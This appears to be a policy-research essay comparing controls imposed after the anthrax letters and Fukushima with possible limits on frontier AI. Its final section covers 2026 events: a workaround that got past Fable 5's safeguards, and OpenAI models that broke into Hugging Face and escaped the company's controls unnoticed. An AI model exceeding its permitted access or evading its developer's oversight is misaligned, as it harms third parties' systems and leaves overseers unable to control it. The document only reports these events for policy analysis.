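The number of people permitted to work with the agents thus rose 24% in four years, even though the law had made the agents harder to obtain. These figures are limited because the totals include maintenance, security and computer staff, and because some laboratories count each room separately while others count a whole suite as one. Nobody knows how many people had access in 2001, because laboratories that only possessed the agents did not have to register. The building boom began in the 1990s, before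 the letters, and accelerated after the attacks, according to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013).

There was a reasonable case for expansion, since scientists can't develop a vaccine or a test for a disease without studying it, and the letters had shown that the country might need both quickly. But GAO found that agencies had each decided what to build without a national assessment of how much was needed. No agency was responsible for counting all the level 3 and 4 laboratories or judging their combined risk. In Britain, by contrast, a new high-containment laboratory had to notify a regulator and get its consent or a licence before starting work.

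### From foreign terrorists to an army scientist

The letters carried the date of the 11 September attacks and the words "Death to America" and "Allah is great". Bergen writes for the Combating Terrorism Center that they shaped President Bush's view of the terrorist threat. Some people suspected Iraq, and in October 2001 ABC News reported that the powder contained bentonite, an additive associated with Iraq's weapons programme, though the White House denied it. For several years the FBI did not know whether a foreign state, an international group or someone in the United States was responsible.

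The bacteria belonged to the Ames strain, which suggested that they came from a laboratory. Scientists had isolated the strain from a cow in Texas in 1981 and sent it to the army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland. The FBI's interest in Steven Hatfill, a former researcher there, became widely known in 2002, but the bureau later cleared him. By 2007 the FBI had concluded that the spores came from a flask called RMR-1029, kept by Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine specialist at the institute.

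Ivins killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment. A week later the FBI publicly called him the sole culprit, and the Justice Department closed the case in 2010. The government's other evidence included his unexplained late nights in the laboratory just before each mailing and samples he allegedly falsified to mislead investigators. No court tested the evidence, because he never stood trial.

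The FBI asked the National Academies to review its science, and in 2011 their National Research Council concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The genetic tests were consistent with an origin in Ivins's flask but did not prove it, because similar mutations might have arisen independently in another laboratory's stock. The link was weaker than the Justice Department had stated. The spores had been grown at least once more after leaving the flask, if they came from it, so it could not have been their immediate source. The reviewers found no sign that anyone had added a substance such as bentonite to make the powder spread. They did not assess the police evidence or say whether Ivins was guilty.

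Later reviews found similar weaknesses. An FBI team had recommended experiments in 2007 to see whether the mutations might occur outside Ivins's flask, but nobody carried them out, according to PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation*. GAO's *Anthrax* (2014) criticises the FBI for not measuring the uncertainty in its genetic comparisons, though it takes no position on the FBI's conclusion. The evidence that the anthrax came from a laboratory's stock is much stronger than the evidence that Ivins was guilty, because nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of the Ames strain.

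### Whether the controls fitted the threat

Congress passed both laws years before the FBI settled on Ivins as its suspect, and the restrictions would have suited a case like Harris's better. Requiring registration for possession would have made Harris's order plainly illegal. But Ivins had worked at the institute for 28 years and had every permission he needed. Nothing in the public record suggests that he belonged to any of the groups the PATRIOT Act barred. He helped the FBI analyse the letters, and in 2003 he received the highest award the Defense Department gives its civilian employees.

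Stricter record-keeping might not have caught him either. The flask originally held a litre of liquid with about 30 trillion spores. GAO explains that someone could have removed a little and added water to restore the volume. Even if colleagues had checked the concentration, the normal error in counting spores could have hidden a loss of up to 5%. A thief could also grow a new batch from an amount far too small for anyone to notice it was gone.

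The rules changed again after the FBI named Ivins. In July 2010 President Obama ordered stricter security for the most dangerous agents. Officials put 13 agents in this category, including anthrax, Ebola and smallpox. Laboratories that hold them must assess staff before giving them access and keep assessing them afterwards, train people to report suspicious behaviour, and maintain three physical barriers and an intrusion alarm. Morse says that the spores' apparent origin in a federal laboratory was important in shaping these changes. Because a regulator and a set of rules already existed, the government could act on the FBI's conclusion almost nine years after the letters, without another disaster to make stricter rules politically feasible.

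It is less clear that vetting can detect someone like Ivins. He passed a lie detector test about the attacks, and he was certified under his institute's programme for screening out unreliable staff in November 2007, when it barred him from its high-containment laboratories. A federal advisory board later found too little evidence that such programmes work to justify imposing a formal one nationwide. Assuming Ivins was guilty, he was the only such attacker among several thousand scientists and technicians over some 60 years, so even a good screening test would mostly raise false alarms. GAO notes that the risk from insiders may grow with the number of trained people, which biodefence spending had increased.

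The Justice Department also argued that Ivins feared the failure of his vaccine work and needed an unexpected event to rescue it. GAO cautions that nobody can establish his motive now that he is dead. If the department was right, the response to the letters gave him roughly what he wanted.

Incident counts can't show whether the controls worked. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories reported no thefts, 88 losses and 639 releases, but investigators confirmed only one loss, of a fungus that a shipping company had destroyed by accident. A theft too small to notice would not appear in such reports, and some laboratories did not report what they knew. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis from a select agent, and the university did not tell the CDC until a year later, after a watchdog group had found out. Morse adds that people with some training can isolate many of the agents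 from nature, which no registration system prevents.

### Effects on research

Some scientists had warned that the rules would slow the research needed to defend against an attack. Dias and colleagues tested this by comparing publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover, as a baseline. Morse summarises the results, and Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, gave the anthrax figures in The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*.

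| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 |
| *Klebsiella* (not covered) | 26 | 17 |

The cost per paper rose nearly sixfold for anthrax and more than doubled for Ebola, but it also rose by about half for *Klebsiella*. After adjusting for that general rise, the increase was about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. The rules may not explain all of this. Morse points out that the study did not separate their effect from the cost of animals and high-containment laboratory work, or from changes in the kind of research. A sudden increase in funding could also have lowered output per dollar even without the rules, since new laboratories take years to produce results.

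The number of papers on select agents rose markedly, and more institutions took part. New scientists entered the field after the laws, though many did not stay. International collaboration declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. Researchers told Dias and colleagues in interviews that working with partners had become slower and more tedious, especially when they had to send samples abroad.

Surveys suggest that scientists found the rules burdensome but acceptable. In 2004 and 2005, over 20% of select agent researchers told Sandia National Laboratories that the rules affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40% said they had spent research money on security. In a later survey, 93.4% agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and respondents rated the FBI background check the most effective part of the rules. Many still worried that an accidental violation could damage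 their careers. These surveys likely understate opposition if they missed scientists who had left the field because of the rules. Claims that laboratories destroyed valuable collections of microbes rather than register them are mostly anecdotal.

These burdens did not lead to a serious campaign for repeal, probably in part because the government that imposed the rules also paid for much of the research. A government would find it much harder to compensate AI companies in this way for a cap on training, since they expect to earn far more from their models than it is likely to offer.

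### Pathogens, models and chips

The select agent rules apply to a list of agents and toxins, which had grown from 42 entries to 65 by the time Morse wrote. A laboratory can test a sample for anthrax, but no comparable test shows whether an AI model is dangerous, because that depends on what people ask it to do, which tools they give it and how they modify it. A regulator could use training compute as a proxy, but developers might later achieve the same capability with less. Even the pathogen list was only a rough guide to danger. The 2005 rules applied the same security to every agent on it, which made legitimate work on the less harmful ones harder, and a president did not order separate treatment for the most dangerous ones until 2010.

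Model weights, like the germs in Ivins's flask, are hard to guard because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, so a stocktake would find nothing missing. Chips are easier to track. They do not multiply, nobody can collect them from soil or a sick animal, and they come from a few manufacturers. A large training run also needs many thousands of them, which use a great deal of electricity. But the same chips run ordinary commercial services, while select agents have few uses outside research, so requiring a licence for large numbers of chips would affect many more businesses.

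A licence of this kind could also allow the total amount of frontier training to grow, as the Bioterrorism Act did with research on pathogens. After an attack that used AI, a government might license developers and vet their staff, then pay the same developers to build more capable models for defence. That would meet the definition of a stringent control but would disappoint anyone who wanted less frontier development. Limiting the total amount of training would require a cap as well as a licence, and Congress never put a comparable cap on research with select agents.

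## How countries responded to Fukushima

Germany capped the total output of a dangerous technology, nuclear power, and later shut it down completely. After the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, the German parliament set a closing date for every reactor in the country. The shutdown is the closest precedent for level 5 on the stringency scale, halting a technology already in wide use. Fukushima is also useful for comparing governments, because many faced the same event in the same week and responded very differently.

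On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off outside electricity to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and its three running reactors shut down automatically. Their fuel kept producing heat, so diesel generators took over the cooling. About 45 minutes later, tsunami waves of about 15 metres hit the plant, which was designed to withstand 5.7 metres, and disabled the generators in its basements (Hoffman and Durlak, 2016, *The Shelf Life of a Socio-Technical Disaster*). The fuel in all three reactors melted, and radioactive material spread over land and sea. The disaster killed about 20,000 people, mostly through the earthquake and tsunami rather than radiation. Nobody could dispute that a nuclear plant had failed, but people could still blame the tsunami, the operator or nuclear power itself.

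### Germany's first phase-out law

Germany had decided to give up nuclear power nine years before Fukushima. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens took office in 1998 after campaigning for a phase-out, and Chancellor Gerhard Schröder insisted on negotiating with the energy industry before going to parliament. The talks with the four largest companies took more than a year, as Roßnagel and Hentschel (2012) describe in *The legalities of a nuclear shutdown*.

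The resulting law of 2002 banned new plants and gave each existing plant a fixed amount of electricity left to produce, based on an average lifetime of 32 years. Companies could transfer allowances between plants, and a plant that had used up its allowance had to close. Two German plants closed under this system by 2005. A similar law for AI would give each developer a fixed total of training compute for all its future models, which would be level 4 on the stringency scale.

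The law did not have lasting support from all the main parties. A centre-right coalition under Angela Merkel, elected in 2009, described nuclear power as a "bridging technology" that Germany would need until renewable energy could replace it. In December 2010 parliament gave the older reactors eight more years and the newer ones fourteen, but kept the ban on new plants. The extension revived the anti-nuclear movement, which was organising protests in the months before Fukushima.

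### From the moratorium to the law of 2011

On 14 March, three days after the earthquake, Merkel's government announced a three-month moratorium. BASE, Germany's federal office for nuclear waste safety, says in *After Fukushima* that the seven oldest reactors stopped operating and an eighth was already offline. The government also ordered safety reviews of all the plants.

Thirteen days later, Baden-Württemberg, a south-western state that Merkel's Christian Democrats had governed since 1953, held an election. The Greens' share of the vote rose from 11.7% to 24.2%. The Christian Democrats still came first with 39%, but the Greens and Social Democrats together won a majority of seats, and Winfried Kretschmann became the first Green to lead a German state. Fukushima was an issue in the election, but so was the rebuilding of Stuttgart's railway station, which had divided the state for months.

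Merkel had meanwhile asked two commissions for advice. The Reactor Safety Commission reported in May that German plants could withstand many external hazards, although the eight closed reactors had weaknesses and would not survive an aircraft crash. The Ethics Commission, whose members included church leaders and social scientists, concluded that Germany could leave nuclear power within a decade. It recommended keeping the eight reactors closed and restoring the 2002 allowances.

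The government adopted that plan. On 30 June the lower house passed it by 513 votes to 79, with eight abstentions (Bundestag, *Endgültiges Ergebnis der Namentlichen Abstimmung Nr. 1*, 2011). The Greens and Social Democrats voted for it even though they had hoped for an earlier end to nuclear power (DW, *Phaseout confirmed*, 2011). Only the Left party opposed it. The law took effect in August. It permanently closed the eight reactors and set a final closing date for each of the other nine, the last at the end of 2022.

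The law Germany passed after Fukushima cut the average reactor's operating life by twelve years compared with the law of December 2010, but it differed from the 2002 law mainly in adding fixed closing dates to the plants' generation allowances. Parliament could pass such a drastic measure in less than four months partly because it was restoring one it had repealed the previous winter.

### What each stream contributed

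In Kingdon's terms, the accident supplied the problem. After Chernobyl in 1986, people in the West could tell themselves that such accidents happened only in the Soviet Union. Fukushima made that harder to believe, although it revealed nothing new about German reactors, which do not face tsunamis of that size. The day after the earthquake, the leaders of the German Greens called nuclear power uncontrollable "even in a high-tech country like Japan". Merkel's government soon gave much the same reason for changing its policy.

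In the policy stream, the 2002 law already provided a legal method for closing plants, which the companies had once accepted. Renewable energy was also growing quickly, from 10% of German electricity in 2005 to 20% in 2011, and Hoffman and Durlak stress that the firms supplying it were eager to replace nuclear power.

Politics also favoured closing reactors. The anti-nuclear movement had organisers and a party in parliament, and several states were holding elections that spring. Leaked minutes of a 14 March meeting with industrialists recorded the economics minister, Rainer Brüderle, as saying that the coming elections had put pressure on politicians and that their decisions were therefore not always rational. The industry association said the minutes were wrong. Fear of losing elections can't fully explain the decision, however, because Merkel went ahead after her party lost Baden-Württemberg.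 She also faced little resistance, since the parties that would normally have attacked a change of course had wanted this one for years.

### The courts and the last closures

During Germany's moratorium, the state of Hesse ordered the energy company RWE to stop two reactors at Biblis. An administrative court ruled the order unlawful in 2013 because Hesse had not given the company a proper hearing and had exceeded its discretion. A higher court rejected the state's appeal in January 2014, according to POWER Magazine's *Forced Closure of Nuclear Plant Is Unlawful, German Supreme Court Rules*. The reactors stayed closed because parliament had since passed a law requiring it, but RWE could now seek damages.

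In December 2016 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the nuclear phase-out law. The ruling, summarized in the court's *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), is unusually relevant to warning shots. The judges accepted that Fukushima had produced no new finding about danger, but held that legislators dealing with a high-risk technology may give weight to an event that changes only the public's awareness of risk. They also held that the state owed redress to two companies that could not use up their 2002 electricity allowances, and to companies that had invested during the few months when the extension of plant lifetimes was in force. Clean Energy Wire's *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros* reports that the government agreed in 2021 to pay the operators €2.4 billion.

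In 2022, Russia invaded Ukraine and Germany lost most of its Russian gas. The resulting energy crisis, the worst in decades, delayed Germany's nuclear exit by three and a half months. Robert Habeck, the Green economy minister, proposed keeping two of the last three reactors as an emergency reserve for the winter. The operators objected that reactors take weeks to turn on or off, according to Power Technology. Parliament instead let all three run until 15 April 2023, and they closed that day. In 2026, Germany had no active plan to restart or replace its reactors and had begun to demolish some of them.

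### Japan's shutdown and restarts

Japan shut down all its reactors without passing a law to do so. Reactors had to stop for inspection about every thirteen months. After the accident, the national government required new safety tests before any restart, and local leaders were reluctant to give the consent that utilities customarily sought. The reactors therefore stopped one after another. Japan's 54 reactors had provided about 30% of its electricity before the accident, and all had stopped within 14 months, according to World Nuclear News' *Japan proposes replacement of up to 14 nuclear reactors* (2026). Two ran again for about a year from July 2012, but none of the others restarted before 2015.

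In Japan, halted reactors stayed shut unless someone approved a restart, so the halt did not have to be renewed as it would under a sunset clause. Supporters of limits on AI would similarly be in a much stronger position if developers needed new permission for each large training run.

Japan's old nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In September 2012 Japan replaced it with an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority, which issued stricter standards the following year and required every reactor to meet them before restarting. This is a level 3 power. In 2024 the authority refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because of a possible active fault underneath. Courts have also stopped reactors that had passed the authority's examination, including at the Takahama and Ikata plants, according to ERIA, an international economic research institute.

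The Japanese government in office after the accident planned to end nuclear power by the 2030s. The Liberal Democratic Party, which had built up the industry over decades, won the election of December 2012 and abandoned that plan. Large crowds had protested against nuclear power in Tokyo, but their movement had little effect on election results. *A New Wave Against the Rock* examines why. Unlike opponents of nuclear power in Germany, who could vote for the Greens, the protesters had no strong party to support, and many other voters cared more about the economy.

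The first reactor to meet the new standards restarted in August 2015. In 2023 the cabinet decided to allow new reactors and to let existing ones run for up to 60 years instead of 40. The 2025 energy plan aims to raise the nuclear share of electricity from 8.5% to about 20% by fiscal 2040. In January 2026 Tokyo Electric Power, which ran Fukushima Daiichi, restarted a reactor for the first time since the accident, bringing the number of restarted reactors to 15 (*Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026*, 2026). *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* partly attributes the government's renewed interest in nuclear power to expected demand from data centres for generative AI. The government then adopted a target of rebuilding two to five reactors by the 2040s (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan aims to rebuild 2-5 nuclear reactors by 2040s*, 2026).

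Japan's return to nuclear power remains slow and fragile. In January 2026 it emerged that Chubu Electric Power had falsified earthquake data for its Hamaoka plant. In September its president and chairman resigned, and the company withdrew its application to restart two reactors there. Fifteen years after the accident, fewer than a third of the original 54 reactors had returned to service. Japan has reversed the halt in policy, but the accident still greatly limits how much nuclear power it produces.

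### Responses elsewhere

The table compares the two countries with six others. The shares show how much of each country's electricity came from nuclear power in 2010.

| Country | Nuclear share | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 23% | Closed eight reactors and set closing dates for nine |
| Japan | 29% | Left the fleet idle, created a new regulator, then began restarts |
| Switzerland | 38% | Banned new plants but let existing ones keep running |
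| Italy | 0% | Rejected plans to build new plants |
| France | 74% | Ordered stronger protection for vital safety systems |
| Britain | 16% | Reviewed safety and kept its plans for new plants |
| United States | 20% | Required safety upgrades and went on licensing plants |
| China | 2% | Suspended approvals for about 19 months, then resumed building |

The Swiss cabinet decided in May 2011 not to replace the country's five reactors. The lower house backed the decision by 101 votes to 54, with 36 abstentions, according to Digges (2011). Swiss voters rejected fixed closing dates for the existing plants in 2016 but approved a ban on new ones in 2017. In 2024 the government proposed lifting the ban.

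Italy had closed its plants after a referendum in 1987. Silvio Berlusconi's government wanted to build new ones, and its opponents had collected enough signatures for another referendum before the accident. In June 2011, about 94% of those who voted rejected the plans. The opponents had prepared their proposal well, but their task was also easy because Italy had no working reactors to close. By 2025, another Italian government was preparing legislation to bring nuclear power back.

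The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a task force, which made twelve recommendations within four months. The task force concluded that a similar sequence of events was unlikely in the United States and that plants could keep operating. French officials likewise treated the accident as a problem of extreme natural hazards. They required operators to add a "hardened safety core", meaning extra protection for the systems that prevent a meltdown. These changes improved safety, but they are at about level 2 on the stringency scale.

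In 2015, France set a legal target of cutting nuclear power from 75% of its electricity to 50% by 2025. Hoffman and Durlak found that the law's supporters mainly wanted a more varied energy supply and did not seem to be reacting to Fukushima. France postponed the target in 2019 and abolished it in 2023.

### Why the responses differed

Hoffman and Durlak compared the United States, France and Germany by coding the causes that official documents gave for the accident. American and French reports mostly attributed it to a rare natural disaster, which suggested that better protection would be enough. German engineers began with a similar explanation, but three other influences made the accident seem more relevant to Germany: the renewable energy industry, the Ethics Commission, and old cultural and political ties with Japan that protesters could invoke.

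The evidence for the last of these is weak. The United States has close ties with Japan too, but it reached the opposite conclusion. The study also includes Germany partly because its response was unusual. With only three countries, almost anything peculiar to Germany could look like a cause.

*The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies* (Bernardi, Morales and colleagues, 2018) covers twelve established democracies from March 2011 to March 2013, using news reports, opinion surveys, editorials and parliamentary records. It suggests that an event is more likely to change policy when intense protest is in line with public opinion and backed by major political allies. It also suggests that such protest is more likely where opponents can use an existing debate and organisations. These are hypotheses for later work, so the twelve countries should not count as a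 test of them. But they fit Germany well, and they help explain why Japan's protests achieved less.

A shift in public opinion was not enough by itself to change nuclear policy. In the United States, support for building more nuclear plants fell from 57% in 2008 to 43% after the accident, but national policy barely changed. Voters influenced policy where they had a credible anti-nuclear party, as in Baden-Württemberg, or could decide the question directly, as in Italy.

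Countries' dependence on nuclear power only partly explains their responses. France's heavy dependence gave it a reason to keep its reactors, but Switzerland relied on nuclear power more than Germany did and still decided not to replace its reactors. Britain and the United States relied on it less than Germany did and kept using it. Dependence may affect how quickly a country gives up nuclear power more than whether it decides to, since Italy could stop immediately while Switzerland allowed decades.

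Ownership may also have made a difference. The French state owned most of the company that ran its reactors, so closing them early would have destroyed public assets. In Germany the losses fell mainly on private shareholders at first, though the courts later shifted some of the losses to taxpayers. But the pattern is not reliable. Britain's reactors belonged largely to the same French company, and America's mostly to private ones, yet neither country chose to give up nuclear power.

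### What the German exit cost

Compensation was only a small part of the cost. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to estimate how Germany would have produced its electricity without the closures. They found that coal and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear output. In 2019 they first estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year. More than 70% of that came from air pollution, which they estimated caused some 1,100 extra deaths a year. In the version of the study published in 2022, they estimated the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. They concluded that the benefits of avoiding accidents and nuclear waste were much smaller than these costs.

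The estimate may attribute too much coal use to the closures if the exit led Germany to build wind and solar power faster than it otherwise would have. Correcting for this could reduce the figure, but Germany had subsidised renewable energy heavily since 2000 and would surely have built a lot of it anyway. Only part of the figure can be attributed to Fukushima, because the 2002 law would have closed many of the same reactors within about a decade.

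A deeper disagreement is about how to value a rare catastrophe. Economists usually multiply the harm from an accident by its probability, which gives a small number for a well-run reactor. People may reasonably want to pay more than that to avoid making a densely populated region uninhabitable. Still, deaths from coal smoke are much more certain than a reactor accident. The uncertainty is far greater with AI, because experts' estimates of the probability of a catastrophe differ by several orders of magnitude.

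Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that Japan's halt also increased deaths in very cold weather, because replacing nuclear power with fossil fuels raised electricity prices and people used less electricity. They estimate that these deaths outnumbered those from the accident itself. A halt can therefore cause deaths that few voters notice, although the comparison leaves out any later accident the shutdown may have prevented.

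### Two tests for halting AI

The German case suggests asking whether a way to halt the technology already existed, and had support, before the accident. Germany had a law it could restore, and Italy had a referendum under way. The United States had neither, and a fall in public support for nuclear power led only to safety upgrades. AI looks more like the American case. No leading AI country has an earlier limit on total training compute that legislators could restore, and no developer has accepted a schedule for winding down its work, as the German energy companies once did.

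Countries can also give up a technology more easily when it has good substitutes. A household can use electricity from wind, coal or a French reactor in the same way, but the nearest substitute for a more capable AI model is the current one. A halt to training would be easier in one respect, because users would keep the models they already have. It would resemble the Swiss ban on new plants more than the German closures. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and businesses already rely on would be much harder. But even a halt to training would deprive companies of the profits for which they are now building data centres, so they would have a strong reason to resist it or demand compensation.

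AI developers could also resume quickly after a halt. Unless the law required otherwise, they would keep their chips, staff and model weights, as Japanese utilities kept most of their reactors. A later government would then only need to lift the restriction, whereas a German government that wanted to restore nuclear power would have to repair or rebuild power stations.

Germany could phase out nuclear power without other countries doing the same. The decision cost money and harmed public health, but no rival gained a decisive military or economic advantage by keeping its reactors. A government considering a halt to frontier AI would worry that rivals would gain such an advantage by continuing, so the German precedent probably makes a halt look easier than it would be.

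## What governments did after the AI incidents of 2026

In June 2026, a US government order led a company to withdraw two frontier models worldwide. The withdrawal lasted only 18 days, unlike Germany's permanent closure of its nuclear reactors. It was a stringent control, at level 3 on the stringency scale, and it came more than five weeks before OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The breach led to letters, an investigation and a negotiation in the Senate, but Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by the November elections.

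### A voluntary framework

Officials were already worried about AI-assisted hacking in the spring. Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it spent the ten weeks before 30 June working with the government on its new approach to frontier models. That work therefore began in late April, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its ability to find software vulnerabilities.

The result was an executive order, which President Trump signed on 2 June after the White House had abruptly postponed the signing of a nearly identical text in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). One of the few changes favoured the industry. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer released it to other trusted partners, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis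 by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed order allows 30 days, though some industry officials wanted 14.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs agencies to design a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may offer the government early access to these models, but they don't have to. This part of the order also expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model, so the framework is at level 0 for developers.

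Much of the rest of the order concerns defence. Agencies had to strengthen their own systems, make AI security tools available to rural hospitals and small banks, and set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. The attorney general had to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Like the biodefence programme after the anthrax letters, the order makes the dangerous technology part of the remedy.

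### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that used it to defend computer systems.

On the afternoon of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to both models, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

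The Trump administration and Anthropic disagree about how serious the problem was. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives the administration's side and reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the method revealed no such abilities and that several weaker models, including some made by its competitors, could find the same vulnerabilities.

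Anthropic has an interest in this account, but outsiders can check part of it because the company named the models it had tested. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, so it evidently thought there was something worth fixing.

On 26 June the government let approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored access the next day. It also promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models, report serious safeguard failures quickly, dedicate staff and computing power to joint research, and work towards a shared voluntary standard.

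### An old law and a new use

Commerce could act within three days of the release because it relied on powers it already had. It sent an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for a particular transaction. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation meant to keep goods from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

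Neither had been used this way before. The regulation concerns certain countries, but the letter covered every foreign national. It was also unclear whether letting someone use a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that inside the United States, only a "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner counts. Fable users get answers to their questions without seeing the model's weights. The government had said in 2016 that potential access alone to a technology is not a release, and Mayer Brown cites three earlier official opinions that using software remotely is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not clearly have that power already.

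Commerce's best reply is probably that access to a model can transfer some of the technology, because a rival can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. The Harvard essay argues that this is unpersuasive because export rules already exempt a similar case. Giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that computers run doesn't count as an export, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which removed most of the reason for a court to settle the question.

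Members of both parties disliked the process. In a letter of 18 June published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked what evidence Commerce had, whether other companies' models had the same abilities, and whether the department had skipped the public notice that the 2018 act requires. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone.

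Kessler also suggested that companies could face pressure to follow the voluntary framework. Asked how the government could get the next developer to cooperate, he said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June order. There are signs that this worked. On 26 June another developer limited the release of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also gone through government reviews, which the company called unsustainable.

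The June episode does not fit the usual argument about focusing events, because no one had been hurt and the public learned of the problem only after officials had acted. A broad law gave one department enough discretion to impose a stringent control and then to drop it within three weeks. The order was narrower than its effect, since it concerned foreign users and would have allowed an American-only service.

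### Congress's questions for OpenAI

After OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Congress responded mainly by asking for information. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) published an open letter on 29 July calling for a congressional investigation. On 3 August Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, announced a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to MLex's *US Congress calls on OpenAI to explain AI security incident* (2026).

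Ogles and Ramirez requested a briefing in a letter published by House Homeland Security Democrats (2026). They were concerned that the models had overcome OpenAI's controls and that the company seemed not to have noticed in real time. They also worried that safeguards can stop defenders from using AI models to investigate an attack, as Hugging Face had found.

On 4 August a group of senators wrote to the administration about its power over models. In the letter, quoted by the Office of Senator Warner (2026), they accepted that the June restrictions may have answered real security concerns but warned that opaque and unpredictable decisions can do harm of their own. A letter released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) that month argued that such decisions would push customers towards Chinese models. It noted that one Chinese AI laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June order,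 and that Hugging Face had had to use a Chinese model. Senators were thus using the breach to argue against one kind of government control while others were using it to demand more.

On 10 August Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led 28 members of Congress in a letter asking OpenAI for its records of the attack (Office of Rep. Casar, *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident*, 2026). In a second letter, his office urged the Speaker of the House to hold open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). OpenAI replied to the first letter on 31 August without releasing the records, and Casar called the reply insufficient.

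Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont went furthest, asking OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in an open letter on the same day to pause AI development (Sanders, 2026). He cited the loss of control over AI models that all three companies had reported and the news that researchers had used AI to create new viruses. He also quoted each company's earlier promises to stop if its safeguards could not keep up. He ended by warning that he and his Senate colleagues would act if the companies did not. His request for a pause is at level 0, whereas a halt required by law would be at level 5, and he had no majority to back his threat.

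### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Attention rose again when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, quit on 8 September and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Hajdari (2026), in *A gamble with our lives*, reports that he left after a summer of containment failures and amid a new push in Congress to ban superintelligent AI. Coxon's post on X had more than 115 million views by the next day. He left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That made his warning harder to dismiss as marketing, as some people had dismissed the breach.

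The resignation was closer to what Kingdon called a symbol, something that reinforces a worry people already have. It was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because it did no harm and involved only Coxon. Two days after Coxon resigned, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI through the subcommittee he chairs. In a letter first published in a separate Axios *Scoop* (2026), he called the company "reckless" for not doing more once its researchers knew the agents were out of control. He also cited three Anthropic researchers who had said that week that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade.

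Hawley wrote that he was responding to the findings of OpenAI's own investigation, which the company had recently released with many details redacted. The breach therefore seems to have been the main reason for his investigation, though the researchers' warnings that week may have affected its timing.

### OpenAI says the window is open

The day after Coxon resigned, OpenAI used Kingdon's term "policy window" in the title of *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. In it, Chris Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, urged Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements before it adjourned. He asked for common tests, independent assessments, better security and clear rules on reporting incidents. He also wanted companies to notify any organisation whose systems their models had broken into, which would have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

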